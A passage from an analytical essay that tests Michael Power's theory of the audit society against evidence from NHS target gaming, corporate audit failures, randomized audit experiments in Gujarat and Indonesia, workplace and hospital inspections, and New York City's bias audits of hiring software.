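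Some of the improvement was false. In a third of ambulance services, inspectors found signs that staff had "corrected" response times, and the records showed a suspicious number of ambulances arriving in just under eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside so that the four-hour clock would not start. Others put trolleys in hallways and classified them as beds. Nine hospital trusts improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records.

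Patient surveys give a rough idea of how much of the reported improvement was real. The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in accident and emergency rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% two years later, when the official figure was 96%. Patients did notice shorter waits, but the official figures probably overstated the hospitals' performance.

Only some of the gaming was colonization. When a clerk changes an ambulance's recorded response time from nine minutes to eight, the record improves but the ambulance is no faster, which is decoupling. Colonization occurred at a large hospital that met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. New patients really were seen sooner, but the hospital was setting priorities by the target instead of by who most needed an eye doctor. Its own incident forms showed that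 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher.

Later research is more favorable to the targets. Carol Propper and colleagues (2010) compared England with Scotland and found that the targets shortened waits for planned treatment, with no sign that hospitals had cut less closely monitored care to do so. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye (2021) found that the four-hour target led doctors to admit more patients but reduced deaths among the patients it affected. Good average results can nevertheless coexist with terrible care at individual hospitals. The public inquiry into Mid Staffordshire, a trust where patients suffered appalling neglect, concluded in 2013 that the trust's leaders had pursued targets and financial balance at the expense of acceptable care.

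Bevan and Hood regard too little auditing of performance figures as part of the problem, which is awkward for Power. The health service had many inspectors and auditors, but nobody systematically audited the figures behind the star ratings. When the Audit Commission made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002, it found errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood call this gap an "audit hole" and suspect that ministers preferred not to look into it. Their remedies include a proper audit of the data, less advance notice of exactly what will be measured and when, and more visits in person.

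### Can the premise be wrong?

The hospital case strengthens the objection that Power can claim support both from audits that change nothing and from audits that change a great deal. Power now also accepts that audits can do good, so his theory has a category for every result. It can't be tested unless it also predicts which result to expect.

The results are at least distinguishable. An eye clinic, for example, might see 50 new patients and 50 follow-up patients a week, and then get a target of 70 new patients.

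| What the clinic does | New patients reported | New patients seen | Follow-up patients seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fakes the figures (decoupling) | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Cancels follow-ups (colonization) | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| Adds an evening session (improvement) | 70 | 70 | 50 |

The ministry receives the same figure of 70 in the last three cases. Phoning a sample of the supposed new patients can reveal the faking, and counting follow-ups can reveal the cancellations.

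The clinic manager's choice should depend on how much each option costs her. Suppose that missing the target would cost her £100,000 in funding. An evening session costs £60,000. Cancelling follow-ups costs £20,000 in complaints and extra work. Faking costs £5,000 in staff time, plus a £200,000 penalty if she is caught. If the chance of being caught is 5%, faking costs £15,000 on average and is her cheapest option. If better auditing raises the chance to 10%, faking costs £25,000 on average, so she cancels follow-ups instead, and the auditors have turned decoupling into colonization.

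Suppose the ministry notices and imposes a fine that raises the cost of cancelling follow-ups to £70,000. She goes back to faking, which still costs only £25,000, instead of adding the evening session. The evening session becomes her cheapest choice only if the ministry both protects follow-ups and catches more than 27.5% of fakers. If missing the target cost her only £10,000, she would ignore the target.

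Decoupling should be common where records are easy to fake and rarely checked. Where little depends on the result, people will probably make only a token effort. Colonization should be common where a lot depends on the result, the figure is hard to fake, and staff can easily take time or money from work that nobody measures. Improvement is likely when staff can neither fake the records nor take resources from unmeasured work, or when the extra work takes little time or money. Not every manager will calculate like this. Bevan and Hood describe some people who share the government's aims and would never falsify a record, though an honest manager might still cancel follow-ups, thinking that the government wants new patients seen.

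The cases fit these conditions fairly well. Ambulance services had an eight-minute target for years before star ratings were introduced, and many fell far short until their ratings depended on meeting it. They reported their own times and were seldom checked, so we would also expect some faking. New Wave lost no orders when it broke Loblaw's code, and nine more violations turned up a year later. But it is easy to find conditions that fit cases we already know. Evidence against the premise would include clinics that faked just as often under frequent checks as under none, or unmeasured work that held up even when the stakes were high and money was short. Propper's comparison with Scotland is some evidence of the second kind.

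Other writers in this tradition have widened the concept, which makes it harder to test. In *Audit Culture*, Shore and Wright (2024) apply the term to any setting where the methods and language of accounting have come to organize life. Their examples include employee-of-the-month certificates and smiley-face buttons for customers. They sensibly acknowledge that these practices work differently in different places, but this means the concept alone doesn't predict how smiley-face buttons will affect a service desk.

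### Failed audits and the reforms that followed

European regulators responded to the failure of the 2010 bank tests by holding stricter ones in July 2011. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed comfortably but needed a government rescue in October. Power described this pattern when he called audits "invulnerable to their own failure". After a scandal, people blame the particular auditors or rules rather than the idea of auditing. In his later work he adds that a critic of any one audit still has to contend with the ideal of transparency, which few people want to oppose.

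The British scandals of 1991 fit the pattern reasonably well. Regulators closed the bank BCCI that July after discovering massive fraud, though its auditor, Price Waterhouse, had been giving its accounts clean opinions. Auditors of British banks had been free to report suspicions to the regulator, and after an official inquiry Parliament required them to do so. After Robert Maxwell died in November, it emerged that he had taken more than £400 million from his companies' pension funds. The Pensions Act 1995 created a regulator for company pensions and required the auditors of pension schemes to report serious breaches. It also set up a compensation scheme, which did not involve auditing and probably mattered most to pensioners.

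Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts in partnerships that it controlled. In 2000 it had paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, made chief executives vouch for the accounts personally, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. Section 404 required managers to assess their company's controls over its financial reporting, and auditors of larger companies to give an opinion on those controls. Congress had responded to a failed audit by requiring audits of the control system, as Power would have predicted. But the ban on selling other services and the personal liability of executives changed incentives without adding any auditing.

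In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash, supposedly in bank accounts in the Philippines, probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. The *Financial Times* reported that for at least three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly whether it held large sums for Wirecard, and had relied instead on documents from the company and a trustee. American auditors had learned to check with outsiders eighty years earlier, after the McKesson & Robbins fraud. Germany's 2021 reform gave the financial regulator power to investigate company accounts itself, made companies change auditors after ten years and increased auditors' liability for mistakes.

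Power is right that none of these governments considered ending the compulsory audit of large companies. But his phrase "more auditing" covers measures as different as an extra signature and a direct call to the bank, so the fact that reformers chose more of it is weak evidence of whether they learned anything.

Andersen is the obvious counterexample. It had about 85,000 staff when a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Andersen's clients still needed auditors, and most moved to the four large firms that remained. With so few left, regulators have good reason to hesitate before destroying another. Germany's audit supervisor fined EY €500,000 over Wirecard and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of listed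 companies and other public-interest clients.

There is also some evidence that reform worked. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 studies of Sarbanes-Oxley and concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved since the Act, but that research linking the improvement to the Act was weak. Peter Iliev (2010) had a better comparison, because Section 404 applied at first only to companies whose publicly traded shares were worth at least $75 million. Companies just above that threshold reported their earnings more cautiously than companies just below it. They also paid much higher audit fees and lost market value. Their investors apparently thought the extra auditing cost more than it was worth, even though it had changed the accounts.

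### When governments cut auditing back

In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies below that line from the audit of their controls. Britain has gone further by exempting small companies from compulsory audits altogether. It began with the smallest in 1994, the year of Power's pamphlet, and has raised the limit repeatedly. Since April 2025 most companies with a turnover of up to £15 million have needed an audit only if their shareholders ask for one.

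British audit reform tests the fifth premise more directly. Carillion, a construction company that ran many public services, collapsed in January 2018, months after publishing accounts that its auditor, KPMG, had approved. Official reviews recommended replacing the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees auditors, with a stronger regulator. According to City AM's *Labour scraps Audit Reform Bill to 'avoid' costs on firms*, the Conservative government shelved the plan in November 2023 and Labour revived it after taking power. The bill would also have applied the strictest rules to more companies and made directors answer for their existing reporting duties. The government abandoned it on 20 January 2026 because of the cost to large companies, according to *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* (2026) by ICAEW, the accountants' professional body. ICAEW says that ministers still intend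 to put the existing regulator on a "statutory footing", but that it does not know what this will mean.

If Power's premise predicts that a scandal will produce more auditing, Carillion counts against it, at least as far as legislation goes. One could reply that the old audit survived its failure once more, but that would again count every outcome as a success. The weaker claim, that a scandal doesn't persuade governments to give up auditing, still stands. When governments do cut auditing back, they usually cite its cost, and seldom its failure to find anything.

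The largest cut in Britain was the abolition of the Audit Commission, one of the bodies that Power had cited as evidence of the audit explosion. The government announced the abolition in 2010, promising to save £50 million a year, and the Commission closed in 2015. Councils then hired private firms, which struggled to find enough staff for the work. For the financial year 2022–23, only 1% of English councils and other local bodies published audited accounts on time. In December 2024 the government announced that it would set up a Local Audit Office.

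## Detection and deterrence: what experiments and records show

When a council's audit arrives years late, the public can lose both detection and deterrence. A timely audit might have found that money was missing, and the treasurer might have left the money alone if he had expected one.

Suppose ten treasurers in a hundred would steal if they thought nobody would check. Auditors who arrive without warning and detect 80% of thefts catch eight of them. If the auditors announce their visits a year ahead and eight of the ten treasurers decide not to steal, thefts fall from ten to two, and the auditors catch only one or two thieves. Auditors too careless to find anything would also have little to report, so the number of findings doesn't show whether an audit works.

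To measure detection, a researcher needs a more reliable measurement of whatever the auditor reported on. To measure deterrence, she must compare people who faced different audits but were otherwise alike, and learn what they did from a source other than the audit. The best studies come from places where someone could check independently, by measuring smoke, estimating the amount of stone in a road or counting deaths.

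### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied an audit system that came close to Power's description. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants that might pollute heavily to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

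Auditors needed technical qualifications, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could keep a client for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when the visits, samples and laboratory tests for a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

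To check the auditors' readings, the researchers sent engineers from technical colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, including 73% that were between 75% and 100% of it. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

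The auditors booked their visits in advance and the engineers came unannounced, but this difference can't explain much of the gap. A plant could have run its filters for the auditor and switched them off afterwards, which would make an honest auditor look dishonest. But auditors also booked ahead at the plants where the researchers changed the rules, and most of the gap disappeared there.

The system fits Power's third premise in one way, since auditors produced reassuring reports whatever the plants were emitting. But the reports gave little comfort to the people who dealt with them. Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the information was unreliable. The board reviewed the reports mostly as a formality, and industry had gone to court to get rid of the audits, arguing that the board did nothing with them. The audits continued because the law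 required them.

### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that seemed to need this kind of audit. The researchers randomly chose about half of them to follow new rules for 2009 and 2010. Each of these plants had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, in what the researchers call back-checks.

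In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

By the end of the second year, the results for all the pollutants together were roughly as follows.

| | Usual rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to engineers | 44.3% | 38.5% |
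| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Auditors' detection rate, at most | 35% | 86% |
| Chance that a reading that passed was within the limit, at most | 66% | 92% |

The last two rows are based on the assumption that auditors never reported a violation where there was none, which makes the auditors look better than they were under both sets of rules. Even so, a pass under the usual rules raised the chance that a reading was within the limit only from 56% to 66%, compared with a rise from 62% to 92% under the new rules.

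In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't explain the improvement in reporting. The firms already knew how to measure smoke and did it properly when they had a reason to.

About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new rules polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily have been due to chance.

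The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. When a plant was less than 50% over the limit, fewer than 10% of the board's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off its power. For plants above ten times the limit, more than 70% were. A plant slightly over the limit had little reason to clean up even if its audit report was honest, so better detection deterred only the plants that expected a severe penalty.

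The result for emissions is less certain than the one for honesty. Part of it comes from a few plants with extremely high readings, and the estimate falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues do give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors if it had gone on longer.

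The experiment also cannot show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect their pay, which suggests that the pay incentive mattered. But the researchers suspect that the changes depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no back-checks can keep the extra money without reporting more accurately. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business, which works against the back-checks.

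### Village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested deterrence by changing the chance of an audit. More than 600 villages in Java were each building a road with public money, and a village normally had a 4% chance of a government audit. Officials in about half of the villages learned that an audit was certain. Engineers later independently estimated what had gone into each road and what it should have cost, and Olken compared their estimates with what the village claimed to have spent.

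According to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, the share of road spending that went missing fell from 27.7% to 19.2% when an audit was certain. That is about $850 less missing on a $10,000 road. The improvement was real, because the villages put more materials into the roads instead of changing the prices in their accounts.

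The government agency that did the audits was often considered corrupt. Village officials evidently still took an audit seriously, which is encouraging for countries without perfectly honest auditors. But nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. Project leaders in these villages also gave more jobs to their relatives, so some may have found another way to profit. Since Olken raised the chance of an audit to 100%, the experiment shows little about what a government would gain by auditing 10% of villages instead of 4%.

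Olken also tried something closer to the local, face-to-face accountability that Power preferred. In some villages the project invited more people to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, or gave out anonymous comment forms. On average this had little effect. It reduced missing wages but not missing materials, perhaps because labourers know whether they were paid but can't see how much stone is under the road surface.

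In a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the data behind this average and found that participation greatly reduced missing spending in villages where an audit was not certain, but had no effect where one was. Villagers may have stopped watching because they thought the auditors would do it for them. This is some of the best evidence for Power's complaint that audits displace other forms of accountability. However, it comes from dividing up an old experiment in a new way, so another experiment should test it before anyone relies on it.

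### Workplace inspections in California

Safety inspectors usually visit workplaces that seem dangerous, which makes their effect hard to measure. An inspected factory may have more injuries than an uninspected one because it was already more dangerous. If the inspectors came after an unusually bad year, injuries would probably have fallen without them. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons can be highly inaccurate even after researchers adjust for such differences.

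California's safety agency chose some workplaces for inspection at random. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been equally eligible. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, wages or sales.

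The estimated fall in the cost of injuries was larger than the fall in their reported number, which suggests that employers who expected another visit were not simply reporting fewer injuries. Cuts and bruises are the easiest injuries to hide, so underreporting would have reduced the number more than the cost.

Unlike most auditors, these inspectors could order repairs and issue fines. The benefit may have come partly from repairs to faults they found and partly from fear of the next visit, but the study can't separate the two. It also doesn't measure any care that employers took because an inspector might come, since both groups of workplaces faced that possibility. The 9% is therefore the effect of an actual visit, while Olken measured the effect of knowing that an audit was coming.

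The same three researchers later studied a larger federal programme (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023). It targeted workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. They estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a reduction of about 9%, so the California result is unlikely to be a fluke.

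### Accredited hospitals

To be paid by Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, an American hospital generally needs either accreditation from a private body or approval from a state agency that surveys it, and it can choose which. The largest private accreditor is the Joint Commission, and hospitals pay it for the service.

Lam and colleagues (2018) compared about 3,300 accredited hospitals with about 1,100 that state agencies had surveyed instead. Among Medicare patients with 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days in accredited hospitals and 10.6% in the others. This difference did not meet the study's preset threshold for statistical significance. Death rates after surgery were the same. Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer readmissions for the medical conditions. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by lesser-known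 organizations.

Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, told reporters that "it really makes you worry" (Advisory Board, 2018). Large, wealthy hospitals are more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation, so one would expect their patients to do better even if accreditation achieved nothing. But both groups of hospitals were checked, so the study shows only that private accreditation adds little to a state survey. It doesn't show what would happen to a hospital that nobody checked, and the result would look much the same whether both kinds of check were useless or both worked well.

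Pellegrini (2019), replying in a column for the American College of Surgeons, argued that researchers should look at the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. He cited a count of 170 published statistical analyses, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification and four were negative. The first point is fair, since an accreditor that checks infection control shouldn't be expected to reduce every kind of death. The count is less persuasive because it treats weak and strong studies equally and leaves out any unpublished disappointing results.

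### The week of the survey

The Joint Commission surveys hospitals unannounced. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) tests whether patients did better during these visits. It compares Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during a survey with those admitted in the three weeks before and after, using data from 2008 to 2012.

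Of the patients admitted during survey weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks. The largest difference was in major teaching hospitals, where the rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. After adjustment, the fall was 0.38 percentage points, or about one fewer death for every 260 patients. The uncertainty range was 0.03 to 0.74 points, so the true effect could be very small.

This difference is no bigger than the one Lam's team treated as inconclusive, but it is better evidence of cause. Each hospital served as its own comparison, so its wealth and size could not explain the result. The number of patients and the length of their stays didn't change noticeably either.

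It is unclear what the staff did differently. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article, that the improvement did not seem to come from the things surveyors focus on, such as hospital infections. The researchers suggest that doctors and nurses were more vigilant because someone was watching. Healthcare Dive reports an estimate that the same vigilance all year could prevent 3,600 deaths in large teaching hospitals. The estimate assumes that staff can sustain this vigilance, but death rates were higher again after the surveyors left, which suggests that would be difficult.

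If hospital staff take more care while surveyors are present, the surveyors see better care than most patients get. This deterrent effect helps the patients admitted that week, but it makes ordinary lapses harder to detect, even when nobody hides anything.

### Inspecting the auditors of company accounts

No comparable experiment exists for audits of large companies' accounts, but regulators do inspect samples of these audits. In the United States, this is the job of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal. It published its latest results for the six largest audit firms in August 2026. The table shows the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

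| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

For the four largest firms together, the rate fell from 20% to 8% in a year. It can be much higher for smaller firms and other kinds of client. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors faulted 66% of the brokerage-firm audits they reviewed in 2025. The PCAOB chooses most of its sample based on risk, so these figures are not estimates for all audits.

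An audit is deficient if the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it. The accounts may still be right. If the bakery's auditor took the managers' word that there was £3 million in the bank, her audit was deficient even if the £3 million was there. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the audit profession, says that 13% of the 312 audits inspected at the six firms were deficient, but that only one company in the sample had to restate its accounts. More errors may surface later. Accounts can also be wrong when the audit was not deficient, since an auditor may follow every rule and still be deceived by a skilful forgery.

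Records of fraud are an incomplete measure of what audits detect and deter. In a 2024 survey of about 1,900 cases, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that external auditors were the first to detect only 3% of them, while tips exposed 43%. The 3% is not the auditors' detection rate, because many of the frauds were too small to matter to a company's accounts, and others may have come to light before an auditor could find them. The survey also omits frauds that people decided not to commit because they expected an audit.

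### Better audits or gentler inspectors?

A fall in the reported deficiency rate can mean that audits have improved or that inspectors are detecting a smaller share of the deficient ones. Suppose 25% of audits are deficient and inspectors detect 80% of those, so the reported rate is 20%. The reported rate would fall to 8% if firms improved until only 10% of their audits were deficient, but also if firms changed nothing and the inspectors' detection rate dropped to 32%.

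EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who worked for 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, is sceptical. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that chance explains the fall at the four largest firms. He says the rate would have been between 14% and 17% if the recent trend had continued. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. Firms can also challenge draft findings in private, and Kramer suspects some succeeded, though he admits this is speculation.

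Earlier figures weaken his argument. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives a rate of 12% for the four firms in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022, so 8% is not far outside the earlier range. The rate also began to fall before the board changed, from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024. Only the steeper fall to 8% was reported under the new members. Comparing the inspectors' draft findings with the published reports would help settle the matter, but the drafts are confidential.

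Britain's results are steadier. In 2025–26, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) judged that 79% of the 116 audits it inspected needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as the year before, according to CPIA (2026). Three audits needed significant improvements, down from ten. The British and American figures are not comparable, because the two regulators grade audits differently.

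Both regulators now want to focus more on the firms' own quality systems. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) calls these systems the most important route to lasting improvement, and Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports a similar plan in the United States. This is Power's control of control, applied to the auditors. The FRC concedes that progress on the systems does not always lead to consistently good audits. It knows this because it still inspects individual audits, and a regulator that stopped inspecting them would find the problem harder to notice.

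### What the informative audits had in common

Benefits were clearest in the Gujarat reforms, the Indonesian villages and the California workplaces, where the auditee neither chose nor paid the auditor or inspector. They look weaker in the usual Gujarat audits and hospital accreditation, where the auditee does both. This comparison is suggestive at best, since the studies differ in many other ways, and patients did better during Joint Commission surveys even though hospitals pay for them. The best evidence that independence from the auditee matters comes from Gujarat, where audit firms reported more honestly once the plant could no longer replace them.

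Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no audit market in which the auditee does not hire the auditor directly. The Audit Commission, which used to appoint the auditors of English councils, was an exception, but the auditee does hire the auditor for most company audits and certificates, and for many evaluations of AI models. Random assignment would need some changes to work for large companies. An auditor may need a year or more to understand a bank's books, so the researchers suggest assigning auditors for several years at a time.

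Taking the choice of auditor away from the auditee doesn't by itself make the auditor work hard. An auditor on a guaranteed fee could invent the readings instead of taking them. In Gujarat, back-checks made that risky, and the fee was high enough to pay for the measurements. Back-checks needn't be frequent if auditors can't predict them and would lose something by being caught. In Gujarat they covered only one reading in five.

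Someone also has to act on the audit report. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the board might cut off their power, while plants slightly over the limit kept polluting as before. At Rana Plaza, a more accurate audit would have helped only if Loblaw had been willing to act on the findings.

### Where nobody can measure the answer

In all of these trials, researchers could check the facts without relying on the auditor. An engineer could return to the same chimney ten days later, repeat the reading with the same equipment, and show that the auditor was wrong. Such checks made the experiments possible, and in Gujarat they were also part of the reform. The evidence therefore comes from places where auditing is easier to improve than in most organizations.

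The measure was also close to what people cared about, because the river was cleaner when a plant in Gujarat discharged the same amount of water with less pollution in it. A school's test scores, by comparison, can rise without its pupils being better educated. The trials show that auditors can be made to report a figure honestly, but not whether honest reporting of a poor indicator does any good.

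Company accounts fall somewhere in between, because only some items can be checked conclusively. A second auditor can confirm the cash balance with the bank. But if she disagrees with the first auditor's review of what a half-finished bridge will cost, neither may be able to prove the other wrong. For estimates like this, paying auditors to agree with a back-check would reward them for guessing what the second auditor thinks.

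The Gujarat reforms would still do some good in such cases. An inspector whom the school neither chose nor paid would have less reason to flatter it, but would still need a way to recognise good teaching.

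## Algorithm audits required by law in New York and the European Union

New York City's law on hiring software requires auditors to report a ratio that anyone with the data can calculate, so it mostly avoids the question of how to recognise good work. The European Union's law on large online platforms requires auditors to judge whether a platform has met duties such as handling complaints "diligently", which is harder. Both requirements took effect in the summer of 2023, so there is now some evidence against which to check Power's premises.

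### Which employers New York covers

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use software to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, they may not use such a tool without a bias audit and the required notices. An auditor with no financial stake in the result must do the audit every year, and the employer must publish a summary on its website and tell applicants that software will assess them. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 a day. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, will let most makers of hiring software assess themselves.

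The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two shops rank applicants with the same software. One gives the ranking 50% of the weight, the interview 30% and references 20%, while the other gives the ranking 40% and the interview 60%. Only the first shop needs an audit, although the software treats both shops' applicants the same way. Each shop decides for itself whether the law applies to it, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision.

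For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts about New York City's law. Those who knew how the city had drafted it said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken its definition of the tools covered. The researchers conclude that most companies came to regard their tools as exempt.

### The impact ratio

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the software moves to the next stage. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

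The law requires these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. A hypothetical example shows why the combined groups matter.

| Group | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.0 |
| White women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.6 |
| Black men | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.6 |
| Black women | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.0 |

This software advances 40% of men and 40% of women, and 40% of white and 40% of Black applicants. An auditor who looked at sex and race separately would report a ratio of 1 for every group and miss the disparities between groups defined by both sex and race.

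Readers usually compare the ratio with 0.8 because of the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that American federal regulators have used to decide which hiring practices to examine more closely. A lower ratio suggests discrimination but doesn't prove it. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to keep using software with a ratio of 0.3 as long as the employer publishes the figure. The law relies on embarrassment, the fear of lawsuits and the loss of applicants to discourage employers from using such software.

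### What the ratio leaves out

The impact ratio compares how often different groups advance, but it does not measure whether the people who advance can do the job. Software that picked 30% of applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1 and would be useless for hiring. Under federal discrimination law, an employer can defend a test that fewer women pass by showing that the test is related to the work, but a New York auditor does not have to check whether the software's selections are related to the work.

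Many tools score applicants instead of choosing among them. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, though the employer may use the scores quite differently. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is then 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and these are 80 men and 20 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25.

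Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose a large employer has 900 male and 900 female applicants and advances half of each group. A small employer has 100 of each and advances 50 men and 10 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.2. Together, the two employers advance 500 of 1,000 men and 460 of 1,000 women, which allows the small employer to publish a ratio of 0.92.

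New York City's law doesn't require ratios for age or disability, and the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. One reason to leave out small groups is that chance can easily shift their ratios. If software advances 30% of applicants from every group on average, the ratio for a group of 50 will fall below 0.8 about 14% of the time. But the omission mostly affects Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander and American Indian applicants, some of whom may be among those who most need the report.

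*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by Cen and Alur (2024), points out that New York City's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may omit particular periods of past data, as long as the report discloses the omission.

Power's first premise fits the law well. The city wanted fair hiring, but auditors check only one ratio at one stage of hiring. His argument also requires people to treat that ratio as if it were fairness. Some news outlets did so when the law took effect, writing that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist", which an impact ratio cannot prove.

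### Few employers published anything

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports, as a keen job applicant might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer in October and November 2023, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 (about 5%) had posted a report.

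The study can't show whether the other 95% were breaking the law. An employer whose report the researchers didn't find may not use such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It may also have posted the report somewhere hard to find, or paid for an audit and not published the result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

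These results do not fit Power's argument well. He argued that organizations seek audits because being audited makes them look legitimate, yet most of these employers apparently went without, probably because an audit report could hurt them. A published ratio below 0.8 gives a rejected applicant's lawyer a starting point for a case, and complying with the city's law does not protect an employer from a federal discrimination claim. Several auditors told a companion project by Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may have stopped using the software.

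Federal enforcement became less of a threat in April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes. Applicants can still sue.

If employers hide bad results, the published ones will look too good. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and half of the audits contain a worrying ratio. If 40 of the employers with good results publish and only five of the others do, 89% of the 45 published reports will contain no worrying ratio. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. Yet auditors in the companion interviews said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that line. The difference could be due to selective publication, or to auditors remembering their worst clients most clearly.

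### What the published audits contained

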